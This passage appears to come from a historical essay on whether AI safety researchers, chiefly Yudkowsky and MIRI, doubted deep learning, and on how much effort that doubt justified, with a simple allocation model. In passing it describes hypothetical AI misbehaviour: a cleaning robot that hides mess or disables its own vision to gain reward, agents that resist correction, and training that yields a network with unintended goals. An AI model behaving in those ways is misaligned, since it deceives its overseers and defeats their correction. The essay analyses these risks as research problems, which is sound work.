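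Readers still disagree about whether he expected neural networks to fail or only thought that their admirers argued badly. In 2012 LessWrong republished the series with short summaries, which support different readings. The November summary, by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, describes logic and neural networks as "just two different designs out of many possible ones", which implies nothing about the prospects of either. A reader commenting on the December post, MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2012), objected to the claim that making progress requires truly understanding what you are trying to make. The reader pointed out that machine learning routinely produced programs that nobody understood and that beat the alternatives. This was about two months after the Toronto network won the ImageNet contest.

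The milder reading has some support even in the December post. Yudkowsky recounts a conversation in which a man with no technical background praises neural networks for solving problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that they solve problems, but answers that not knowing how your AI works is bad. He also says the belief that people can build AI without understanding it is "not necessarily false".

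But he clearly thought such hopes were unjustified, for capability as well as safety. He believed that AI, like chemistry and biology, would become much easier once scientists had the right insight. His doubt that neural networks would be sufficient was too strong, because inventors have sometimes succeeded without a correct theory. A later critic of these posts pointed out that the Montgolfier brothers flew a hot-air balloon in 1783 while believing that the smoke lifted it.

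Yudkowsky's doubt in the December post also differs from the doubt Marcus and Russell expressed ten years later. They named abilities that neural networks lacked and wanted to add them by combining networks with symbolic methods. Yudkowsky thought instead that the builders lacked understanding, and in November he had pitied the "poor souls" who proposed hybrids of logic and neural networks.

His clearest statement about safety from that year is in a book chapter on AI and global risk. He wrote that neural networks had grown more powerful through decades of tweaking, but that their users didn't know how they made decisions and couldn't easily find out. His nightmare was that the world would end up with mature, powerful techniques that could be combined into a dangerous general AI, and that building a safe one would require redoing three decades of work. He must therefore have thought it possible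 that opaque methods would succeed.

None of these texts expresses the doubt about timing that most experts held. In the November post he used the history of neural networks to argue against that doubt. Researchers took seventeen years to get from the first trainable network to backpropagation, which looks obvious in hindsight. He concluded that theory takes a long time, and that it was foolish to put off safety research because AI was thirty years away.

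### From AlphaGo to GPT-4

Yudkowsky said less about neural networks after 2008, and he spoke cautiously when he did. In a 2010 discussion, he said that projects advertising themselves as general AI failed, and that a sane academic with a good solution to part of the problem would just call it AI. He didn't say that the machine learning of the time could never lead to general AI, though he had the chance.

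A stronger claim about Yudkowsky is that around 2015 he still expected symbolic methods to reach general AI before deep learning did. It rests only on Yarrow Bouchard's memory of a Facebook discussion. Bouchard, who asked in 2023 when Yudkowsky had changed his mind, recalled him saying that deep learning was not the royal road to general AI and leaning toward symbolic methods. In January 2026 Bouchard found the old comments, reported misremembering important details, and asked readers to treat the recollection as unreliable. The claim also fits badly with Yudkowsky's 2008 remark about the computer the size of the moon.

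AlphaGo changed what Eliezer Yudkowsky said about how soon general AI might arrive. In January 2016, when DeepMind announced that the program had beaten the European champion, he wrote on Facebook that this was a sign that little time was left, unlike Deep Blue's chess victory or self-driving cars. In October 2017 he admitted on MIRI's blog that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. But he also thought the results supported what he had believed since 2008. AlphaGo Zero discarded human knowledge of Go and, after three days of playing against itself, surpassed the version that beat Lee Sedol. He thought this showed how suddenly a fairly simple program could overtake human expertise.

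Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop training from human judgements, thought Yudkowsky had inferred too much from AlphaGo. In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano said Yudkowsky was still overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. He asked whether Yudkowsky had a picture of how chess programs had improved over the years, and whether neural networks had caused a visible jump in that progress.

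Some readers suspect that Yudkowsky thought better of neural networks than he let on, because he wouldn't have wanted to advertise a method he considered dangerous. That is possible, and if true, his public statements are a poor guide to his private forecasts. A critic answered that he could simply have kept quiet, or posted a scrambled version of his prediction that would later prove when he made it without revealing it at the time. The bet he lost is better evidence against the theory, since people rarely bet money against what they secretly expect.

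Language models shifted Yudkowsky's view further. In late 2021 Richard Ngo, who worked on AI forecasting and safety at OpenAI, asked him whether GPT-3 counted in favour of Christiano's view over his own. Yudkowsky called it "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", referring to Dario Amodei, who had expected most progress to come from scaling.

Yudkowsky made the plainest admission in March 2023, on episode #368 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He recalled telling people that stacking more transformer layers would not get all the way to general AI. He said that GPT-4 was "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us", and when Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. Google introduced the transformer in June 2017, so he still doubted that this kind of network was sufficient after AlphaGo had alarmed him about how soon general AI might arrive. He remained unsure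 whether more breakthroughs were needed, guessing in a talk soon after the podcast that AI smarter than humanity would arrive after zero to two more as large as the transformer.

Gwern defended Yudkowsky by saying that he objected mainly to opacity and was wrong only about timing. These statements fit the first claim but not the second, since Yudkowsky told Fridman that he had been wrong about how far the method would go.

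### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, collected several of Yudkowsky's forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* to argue that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to other thoughtful researchers. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky expected in 1999, when he was about twenty, that nanotechnology able to destroy humanity would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010.

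In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that began in 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a team of programmers who find some deep insights, go into a basement and write an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", which roughly means data. Garfinkel thinks the past decade has favoured Hanson on this point. He also thinks Yudkowsky's picture, with its emphasis on writing code instead of training, came from the kind of AI that was dominant at the time.

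Yudkowsky had given two reasons for expecting insight to matter so much. A person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the design of the brain can't be very long. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brain as people but contribute nothing to science, which suggested to him that a small improvement in design can make an enormous difference. Garfinkel grants that a fairly short program might match a person, but he points out that this doesn't show how easy it would be to develop one, and that computing power could still be the main obstacle.

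Modern language models support both parts of that reply. The instructions for building and training a transformer are short, but carrying them out in full is very expensive. One defender of Yudkowsky emphasized the first point, arguing that the decade's results supported Yudkowsky over Hanson because simple, general designs that fit in a few dozen lines of code had done so well. Garfinkel himself notes that Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by typing in facts by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

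Ngo objected to this assessment of Yudkowsky's record. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that most other people look better only because they never made a big claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought people should correct for that and then take his ideas more seriously than almost anyone else's. Garfinkel replied that an original thinker is not necessarily a reliable forecaster.

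Garfinkel had said from the start that he had cherry-picked his examples. He later conceded that he had not done enough to support his conclusion about deference and should have explained how he found the examples. He also considered dropping the example about Yudkowsky's use of "coherence arguments", which start from theorems about rational choice and draw conclusions about how powerful AI would behave. But he stood by his main charge that Yudkowsky's record showed a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions.

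The list was chosen to show overconfidence, so we can't use it to judge how good a forecaster Yudkowsky was overall. It does show that his errors were very different from the experts' errors. In 2016 the median expert expected general AI around 2061, while in 2001 Yudkowsky had thought 2008 or 2010 most likely. Like many experts, he believed that new ideas mattered more than computing power. They concluded that general AI was far away, but he concluded that a few people might build it suddenly.

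### Bostrom, MIRI and Open Philanthropy

Bostrom's view on timing was much closer to the experts'. In *Superintelligence* he reported the survey he and Müller had run, and thought its median dates gave too little weight to late arrival. He also noted that Go programs had been improving by about one rank a year and at this rate might beat the world champion in roughly a decade, but AlphaGo did so in less than two years.

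He thought that any system meant to reach general intelligence would need an ability to learn at its core, and he treated neural networks as one of several statistical methods that could be understood in the same mathematical terms. But he described AI as a search for shortcuts to an ideal agent, one that starts with beliefs about every possible world, updates them perfectly on the evidence and picks the best action. In that view, neural networks and their rivals look like different shortcuts to the same ideal. Either this picture or the book's doubt about timing could explain why deep learning stayed in the background, and nothing in the book shows which one does.

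MIRI's leaders had been even less willing to commit to dates. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, concluded that nobody should be confident that AI would arrive within 30 years, or that it would take more than 100. At the end of 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote MIRI's technical agenda, which set out problems that did not depend on whether an AI agent used deep learning or some other method. These included how an agent should reason about mathematical facts it has not yet proved, and how to build an agent that doesn't resist correction.

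Soares explained the reasoning in July 2015, soon after he took over from Muehlhauser. He wrote that many researchers were extending the abilities of deep neural networks without a theory of why they worked so well, and that trial and error had produced many useful applications. He objected to relying on this method for a superintelligent system, because a serious error might leave no chance to try again. His objection was about safety and did not include a prediction that deep learning would fail.

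In May 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, announced that she and two colleagues, half of the research team, would spend most of their time for at least the next year on how to align advanced systems built with machine learning. All three soon left or moved to other work. MIRI nevertheless reported in its April 2017 strategy post that its researchers had come to see general AI before 2035 as more likely.

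Then, in November 2018, Soares described a new programme, most of whose results MIRI intended to keep private. It included a search for a new basis for AI, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go", to replace training by gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that all deep learning uses. MIRI had come to think that general AI might arrive sooner than it had expected, and it responded by looking for an alternative to deep learning. If its researchers had been avoiding neural networks because they thought general AI was far off, the new estimate should have led them to work on them.

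Holden Karnofsky directed Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco foundation that was becoming the largest funder of AI safety research. In May 2016 he put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He described deep learning as a conceptually simple method that applied across many fields, and thought researchers were still very far from having explored its uses.

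Karnofsky's view of timing seems to have been roughly the same as the experts'. The machine learning researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed that year gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2025, eleven years before Karnofsky's date, though the two definitions differ. Unlike most of them, he thought a one in ten chance was plenty of reason to start working on the problem immediately, and that existing methods deserved attention.

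In 2025, a MIRI employee gave the most direct account of how these views fitted together. According to the employee, Yudkowsky's argument never depended on whether general AI would come from deep learning or symbolic methods. He had some guesses about it, and some turned out wrong, but he thought almost any sufficiently powerful system would be extremely hard to make safe, and that deep learning made matters worse. This account is an employee's defence of the organisation, written long after the event, but it is consistent with the 2014 agenda and Soares's post, unlike the idea that MIRI was waiting for evidence about neural networks.

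### Safety researchers who read the critics

Several people in or near the safety community worked through the technical case against deep learning. In early 2017 the mathematician Sarah Constantin argued on her blog that "strong AI", her term for general AI, had not arrived and that deep learning alone would not produce it. She thought that a general intelligence would have to form its own concepts, deciding for itself what things the world contains, and that nobody knew how to make a machine do that. Her reason resembles those that Bengio and Russell gave Martin Ford a year later.

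Ngo's March 2018 post *Deep learning* summarised Pearl, Marcus, Irpan, and Lake and Baroni. He wrote it several years before he joined the arguments about Yudkowsky. In his own project, he had also trained capsule networks, which are designed to track how the parts of an object fit together, to recognise rotated digits and digits with inverted colours. The networks failed on digits that were both rotated and inverted. They had not learned rotation and inversion as rules they could combine, much as Lake and Baroni's networks had not learned to combine "jump" with other words.

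Yet Ngo expected the next breakthroughs to come from some kind of neural network. He thought superhuman performance on a wide range of tasks was a matter of "when, not if", and guessed that people were overestimating what reinforcement learning would do in the short run and underestimating it in the long run. He had much the same evidence as the critics, plus a failed experiment of his own, and treated it as a list of problems that neural networks had yet to solve. A careful reader could therefore know the technical criticism of the time and still expect progress to come from neural networks.

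After an Open Philanthropy workshop in 2018, Jon Gauthier, a doctoral student at MIT, worried that safety methods developed on existing systems might not carry over to general AI. Christiano and others hoped they would, because general AI might use much the same techniques. Gauthier compared the situation to New York in the 1890s, when the city had over a hundred thousand horses and their dung was a serious threat to health. A sensible engineer would have looked for better ways to remove it. But cars then replaced the horses, which ended the dung problem and brought dangers that nobody working with horses could have prepared for.

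Gauthier listed nine basic assumptions of machine learning, including gradient descent, reinforcement learning, and training a system first and using it afterwards. He believed most would probably be obsolete within decades. If so, safety researchers might be working on the wrong problems, or finding solutions that would stop working when the methods changed. Several colleagues replied that some safety research would still be useful after such a change, and he agreed that this was true of the most philosophical parts.

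He admitted that his belief was only an intuition, based on his experience as a computer scientist and his reading in the history of science, and that he found the chance of such a change hard to quantify. The leading systems of 2026 still learn by gradient descent and use reinforcement learning. The assumptions that mattered most to safety researchers have held up so far, though eight years is less than the "decades" in question.

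Taylor wrote about AI forecasts in July 2019, after she had left MIRI and five months after GPT-2 was announced. She argued that people in AI had strong incentives to say general AI was near, because such claims bring in money and attention. She recalled the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese effort of the 1980s that failed to produce the intelligent computers it had promised. She also pointed to technical criticism of the kind Marcus had published. Her essay shows that at least one safety researcher remained doubtful after language models improved. But it mainly concerns the motives behind short forecasts, and a forecast exaggerated for those motives can still turn out to be right.

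### How far they shared the experts' doubts

| Date | Who | Kind of doubt | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | Sufficiency and safety | Builders need to understand intelligence; networks are opaque |
| 2014 | Bostrom | Timing | The experts' dates left too little room for late arrival |
| 2015 | Soares, for MIRI | Safety | Trial and error is too risky for a superintelligent system |
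| 2016 | Karnofsky, for Open Philanthropy | Some doubt about timing | At least a 10 percent chance within 20 years |
| 2017 | Constantin | Sufficiency | Machines can't yet form their own concepts |
| March 2018 | Ngo | Sufficiency of the networks of the time | Published failures, and one of his own |
| 2018 | Gauthier | Sufficiency | Technologies tend to give way to different ones |
| November 2018 | Soares, for MIRI | Safety | A new basis for AI could be transparent from the start |
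| 2019 | Taylor | Timing | People have incentives to predict general AI soon |

Safety researchers did doubt deep learning, but it is only partly true that they shared the experts' doubts for the same reasons. Constantin and Ngo gave technical arguments much like those of Bengio and other researchers in the field. But they wrote in 2017 and 2018, when the neglect of neural networks had already lasted for years, and neither was setting MIRI's research agenda. Bostrom was slightly more doubtful than the experts about timing, but he never gave this as a reason for ignoring neural networks.

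The claim doesn't describe Yudkowsky and MIRI well, though they are the people critics usually have in mind. Yudkowsky doubted that networks would suffice because of a general belief about how science makes progress. His doubt didn't depend on experimental results, so he could have held it in 1988 or 2018, and his technical summary of backpropagation in 2008 was more favourable than his conclusion. MIRI's most common objection was that nobody understood what trained networks were doing. Marcus also listed opacity among his ten concerns, but most experts who doubted deep learning thought it wouldn't work well enough.

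That weakens both the epistemic and the framing explanations, because an objection to opacity fits neither. Yudkowsky's description of his work is some evidence for the framing explanation. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), Harris asked him what he had been doing for the last twenty years. Yudkowsky began by calling himself a decision theorist, and added that many other people would say he worked in AI. AlphaGo had persuaded him two years earlier that time might be short, yet he first identified himself with the study of how an agent should choose rather than the study of the machines he was now worried about. This evidence is limited, because a job description doesn't explain a research programme.

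## Whether doubt justified working on something else

A researcher who thought deep learning was unlikely to lead to general AI could still have had good reason to study it, because a dangerous outcome deserves some preparation even if it is unlikely. In 2016 several safety researchers argued for working on existing methods, though they were not at all sure where those methods would lead.

### Studying a method without betting on it

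Paul Christiano made the argument most fully, in November 2016. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for general AI that people build with roughly the methods they already have, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He claimed only that the chance of this was above 10 percent, but he thought it should probably be the largest focus of research on making AI do what people want.

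One of Christiano's reasons was that the work could start immediately. Nobody knew which network design or training method would win, but he thought this mattered less than it seemed. If four designs were equally likely and each needed a completely different safety method, a researcher who picked one would have a one in four chance of being right. Knowing the winner in advance would therefore make the work at most four times as productive. In practice, some of the work would carry over between designs, so the loss would be smaller.

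Christiano expected some of this work to carry over even to a general AI that needed new ideas, since its builders would probably still use many existing techniques. He also guessed that an hour of safety research would be worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. Early arrival would leave little time to invent new methods, so existing methods were most likely to be used in the most urgent cases.

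Five months earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had made a case for safety research that didn't depend on any forecast of general AI. It described five ways a cleaning robot could go wrong. The robot might knock over a vase while crossing the room because its goal didn't include vases. If its reward depended on seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up or disable its own vision. It might put a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting. It might also use habits learned in an office that are dangerous in a factory. And since no person can check every decision, it would have to learn from occasional checks how to tell rubbish from stray belongings, such as somebody's phone.

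For each problem, Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments that a laboratory could run straight away. One was to train a speech recognizer on standard recordings and then test whether it could estimate how reliable its answers were on noisy or accented speech. They thought it unnecessary to discuss extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and worried that doing so led to imprecise speculation. Even someone certain that deep learning would never produce general AI could have seen some use in these experiments.

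Amodei and colleagues wrote that MIRI had so far "not focused much on applications to modern machine learning". But a month before their paper, MIRI (2016) had announced eight problems about machine learning, and the two lists overlap a good deal. Both include preventing side effects like the broken vase. MIRI also wanted a classifier to detect when its training examples didn't settle the answer, which is close to the problem of the office robot in a factory. For instance, if every tank in the training photographs stood under clouds and every other scene was sunny, the program should ask a person about a tank in sunshine.

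The two groups had also discussed the subject with each other. The main difference was that MIRI wanted theory. In August, MIRI (2016) described its goal as formal models and theoretical tools, on the assumption that highly capable AI would be "qualitatively similar to present-day machine learning systems". Researchers who shared this assumption and chose similar problems still disagreed about whether to run experiments, so doubt about deep learning can't explain that disagreement.

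### How much effort a small chance deserves

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much attention deep learning deserved from people who doubted it. Let p be the credence that deep learning leads to general AI, and let x be the share of the field's effort that goes into making deep learning safe. The remaining share, 1 − x, goes into theory. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort adds the same value, so that going from one researcher to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. Suppose also that each kind of work is useless if general AI arrives the other way. The expected value is then:

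p × log(x) + (1 − p) × log(1 − x)

If p is a field's credence that deep learning will lead to general AI, and x is the share of its effort that goes into deep learning, then at the best split, moving a little effort in either direction gains nothing. At that point p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), so x = p. A field with a credence of 20 percent should put 20 percent of its effort into deep learning.

A theorist could object that theory would still help if deep learning won. If it would supply half the value in that case, the expected value becomes:

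p × [½ log(x) + ½ log(1 − x)] + (1 − p) × log(1 − x)

The best share of effort is now p/2. At a credence of 20 percent, that is still 10 percent of the effort, or two people in a field of twenty. Even at 5 percent, it is half of one person's time.

This version may still undervalue deep learning, because it assumes that research on neural networks would be worthless if another method led to general AI. If that research would supply even a tenth of the value in that case, the best share of effort to devote to deep learning, given a 20 percent credence that it will succeed, rises from 10 percent to 18 percent.

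Other assumptions can lower the share. In the last two columns below, theory is again useless if deep learning succeeds. In one, returns grow as the square root of effort, so they diminish more slowly than logarithmic returns. In the other, returns are still logarithmic, but deep learning research is only a quarter as productive, perhaps because the networks of the time are too primitive for researchers to learn much from them.

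| Credence in deep learning | Theory useless if deep learning wins | Theory supplies half the value | Square-root returns | Deep learning research a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 20% |

Constant returns are a poor assumption for safety research on neural networks in 2014, because the first few people in a subject that almost nobody has studied can usually pick the easiest problems. If returns didn't diminish at all, the best plan would be to put everything into the likelier outcome, and anyone whose credence in deep learning was below one half should ignore it. In its *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), MIRI described its ability to use more money as roughly linear in the number of researchers it could add, which sounds like constant returns, but that was a judgement about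 growing the whole organisation.

The share can also be much higher than p. Suppose somebody gives deep learning a 10 percent chance of working but thinks research on it would be ten times as valuable in that case, because it would work soon. With logarithmic returns and no overlap between the two kinds of research, the best share is 53 percent. This is roughly how Christiano could give prosaic AGI a modest chance and still want it to be the field's largest focus.

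These shares apply to the field as a whole, so MIRI could reasonably work only on theory if DeepMind and OpenAI were already doing enough work on neural networks. This defence applies only from about 2016, when the companies' safety teams formed. Before then, honest doubt could justify giving neural networks a small share of the field's effort. To justify giving them almost none, a researcher had to put the chance that deep learning would lead to general AI at a few percent at most, or have a separate reason to think the work would achieve very little.

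### Who turned to neural networks first

If doubt kept people away from neural networks, those who expected the most from them should have started working on them first. This was true of the best-known optimists. Legg helped found DeepMind, and Amodei was leading safety research at OpenAI by the time he wrote down his belief in scaling. But both worked at places where other people were already building the networks.

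Christiano and MIRI make a better comparison. The speaker in MIRI's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* called it "plausible" that general AI would share many qualities with the machine learning of the time. Someone involved in the research, replying to a question under *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, described the machine learning programme as preparation for a "relatively pessimistic scenario", in which general AI came early and was hardly more principled than deep learning. Neither gave a number, but they don't sound much more doubtful than Christiano, whose estimate was "above 10 percent".

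They disagreed far more about whether anyone could make such a system safe. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) explains MIRI's pessimism by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who want ice cream and use birth control. Similarly, training a network to score well on one goal might produce a general intelligence that wants something else. MIRI therefore expected a general AI built on the principles of existing systems to be "too opaque to align in practice", even if researchers made those systems much more robust.

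Christiano thought the comparison with evolution proved only that the problem exists, because evolution involved no attempt to solve it. People training a network could test it in situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes would lead to different behavior, and could use another system that was nearly as capable to help supervise it. He compared the task to breeding animals to be docile, which is much easier than breeding them to care about one precise goal.

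In the model's terms, MIRI gave deep learning a substantial chance of leading to general AI but expected little return from research on making it safe. A low enough return can justify a small share of effort at almost any credence, so this defends MIRI's choice better than doubt about deep learning's prospects does. But Christiano also answered this defense, arguing that showing a problem can't be solved requires ruling out every possible solution, which nobody had come close to doing. And if the problem was hopeless, the world needed to know, because safety would then depend on persuading developers not to build such systems, and they would want strong evidence. Someone who suspected that neural networks could never be safe therefore had a reason to study them closely, though the networks of 2016 were probably too weak for that research to settle the question.

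### Whether new results changed the research

At first MIRI responded to evidence much as a doubter should. In May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, it moved half its research team to machine learning, and Jessica Taylor gave deep learning's recent progress as the reason. Half was also a generous share. In the model, it corresponds to a 50 percent credence in deep learning if theory is useless when deep learning leads to general AI, and to a 100 percent credence if theory then supplies half the value.

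The following spring, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) cited AlphaGo. MIRI's staff thought AlphaGo mattered because existing techniques had met "surprisingly few obstacles" when scaled up to a game as hard as Go. This lowered their estimate of how many breakthroughs general AI would need. They also reasoned that if general AI came sooner, it was more likely to resemble the machine learning of 2017.

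Yet by the end of that year MIRI was doing less work on machine learning. According to its *2017 in review* (2018), the researchers on the programme had moved on to other projects, and MIRI had found the work "less obviously tractable" than its other research. It could have afforded replacements, since it raised $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times as much as in 2016. So within about a year, MIRI became more confident in deep learning and worked on it less. This may not mean much, because a programme led by three people can end simply because they leave, but doubt about where deep learning was going cannot have been the cause.

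Language models had even less visible effect. From 2017 to 2020, MIRI's main new programme was mostly private and included the search for a replacement for gradient descent. Nate Soares warned in November 2018 that its methods would not sort cat pictures from other pictures any time soon. MIRI gave up the programme at the end of 2020, some months after GPT-3 came out, but said it did so because the research had largely failed.

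In January 2021 MIRI's home page still described its work as "foundational mathematical research". But this was only a slogan, and one of the recent papers listed beneath it, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, was about how training might give a network goals of its own. Still, neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3 produced a change at MIRI as clear as the one that followed AlphaGo.

### Theorists of ideal agents who worked on neural networks

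Like Legg, Jan Leike combined the theory of ideal agents with confidence in neural networks. He wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory of an ideal agent that learns to act well in any environment, under Marcus Hutter, who had also supervised Legg. In 2016 he spoke on the subject at a series of talks organised by MIRI (2016). By early 2017 he was working at DeepMind and had become a research adviser to MIRI (MIRI, 2017). The same year he helped run the joint experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind that trained networks on human judgements.

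In 2018, Leike, Legg and four colleagues set out a larger plan in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A system would first learn from people's feedback which results they want, and its judgements would then serve as the reward for training an agent. Agents trained this way on easier tasks would help people judge tasks that are too difficult for them to judge alone. The plan built on earlier lists of problems by Soares, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano. Christiano had worked with Yudkowsky on mathematical logic in 2013, before he turned to machine learning.

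These cases count against the simplest form of the framing explanation. Leike and Legg had studied ideal agents in as much mathematical detail as anyone at MIRI, and they still went to work on neural networks. The cases also give some support to the epistemic explanation, since among theorists with similar training, those who expected more from deep learning moved towards it. But the theory did influence what Leike and Legg studied. They described safety as a problem about an agent and its reward, which is the preference for reinforcement learning that Hendrycks and Woodside complained about. A researcher who pictured the problem differently might have begun with language models or image classifiers.

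### Which expert opinions they followed

The epistemic explanation would be more convincing if safety researchers had generally deferred to AI experts, but they didn't defer to them on the dangers of AI. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) reported that most computer scientists thought claims of an existential threat from AI were "at best uninformed".

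JASON probably exaggerated how dismissive the experts were. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents how machines that could do most human jobs would affect humanity in the long run. On average, respondents gave an 18 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as an existential catastrophe, and a further 13 percent chance of an outcome that was bad on balance. The most-cited authors gave 8 and 13 percent. These estimates were high enough that a safety researcher could have cited some experts in support. Even so, safety researchers were doing work that most of the machine learning researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 thought less valuable than the field's other problems.

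MIRI didn't defer to experts about its own theory either. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review papers from the agent foundations programme. Some reviewers found some of the work impressive, but the foundation tentatively concluded from the reviews that the research had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other technical work. MIRI continued the research anyway. It may have been right to, since few of the reviewers had thought about the problem for as long as MIRI's own researchers had.

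The experts did not favour MIRI's kind of mathematics either, since Müller and Bostrom's respondents chose logic-based systems far less often than neural networks. Someone who followed the experts on everything would probably not have worked on AI safety at all, but anyone who disagreed with them about the danger and agreed about methods would have had more reason to study neural networks than logic.

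Someone can reasonably trust experts about the failures of existing networks and distrust them about long-term danger, which few of them had studied. But then the doubt has to rest on the failures themselves. The number of experts who shared it adds little, because Yudkowsky and Soares gave little weight to how many experts agreed with them about long-term danger, the question that mattered most to them. In any case, the appeals to expert opinion came mainly from later defenders such as Gwern. Yudkowsky and Soares had their own reasons for doubt, and would probably have kept them if the surveys had come out the other way.

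### What the theory was for

MIRI's defenders would object to dividing effort between two bets. They say the theory was meant to help people understand AI and was never a prediction of how anyone would build it. In 2018 MIRI compared the situation to trying to reach the Moon before understanding Newton's mechanics, when people would need to work out how gravity and orbits behave before arguing about engines. MIRI hoped to give a similar understanding to whoever eventually built general AI. In *Ask MIRI Anything AMA*, an online question session, a staff member explained that MIRI asked how to achieve an outcome in principle, given unlimited computing power or extremely powerful machine learning.

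Agent foundations was not a bet on logic-based AI, so the comparison with the survey's figure for logic is a little unfair. But the older *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes a more practical aim. Most of its questions that researchers could already work on concerned finding "an agent architecture" that would reliably pursue a set of objectives. The value of such a design depends on whether anyone uses it. The search for a replacement for gradient descent was even more clearly an attempt to change how people would build AI.

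Even if the aim was purely understanding, researchers still had to decide how to divide their effort. In the model, the reply amounts to saying that theory would keep its value if deep learning led to general AI. If theory would supply a fraction s of the value in that case, the best share of effort for deep learning is p × (1 − s). That share reaches zero only if s is 1, meaning that people could make neural networks safe without learning anything specific to them.

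In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical safety research, gave about a 20 percent chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build safe AI. He and his colleagues had by then spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for it. He lowered his estimate to about 10 percent to allow for other research that might do the same job. Most of his remaining hope came from the possibility that advanced AI would be quite unlike the systems of 2017. He had found no case in which anyone had used a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner to predict or fix a fault in a real AI system.

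Soares answered that basic theory had helped before. Machine learning researchers routinely justify their methods with Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. He also warned that small early choices can cause serious problems later. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that decision was still causing security flaws more than forty years later.

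Both examples are good, but they don't justify not working on neural networks. Researchers made Bayes's theorem useful in machine learning by applying it to actual learning programs, and only someone who knows C well can see what is wrong with text in C. A safety theorist needed at least a few colleagues doing the equivalent work on neural networks.

The best defence of MIRI is that nobody else would have done its research. MIRI wrote in 2016 that it worked on the parts of the problem least suited to the incentives of universities and companies, and that these would be almost entirely neglected without it. Dewey agreed that other people were unlikely to take them up, and despite his low credence in the work, he wanted someone to keep funding it at about its existing scale. A small chance of being very useful can justify a small programme, but the same reasoning would have justified a small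 programme on neural networks in 2013, when safety researchers were neglecting those too.

Researchers may also have avoided neural networks because they lacked money, skills or computing power, or because they feared speeding up AI. In 2017, MIRI gave this fear as a reason for keeping its exploratory research private.

Doubt could also have caused more neglect of deep learning than it justified. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal 2020) quotes Adam Gleave, a safety researcher at Berkeley, who thought that everyone would ideally agree on the probabilities and then divide up the work, with some people taking the less promising areas. But "people don't work like that", he said, because they want to believe that they are working on the best thing. If twenty researchers each give deep learning a 20 percent chance and each choose another approach that they think is more likely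 to matter, their credences may be reasonable and their choices understandable, but nobody will be studying neural networks when two, or perhaps four, of them should be.
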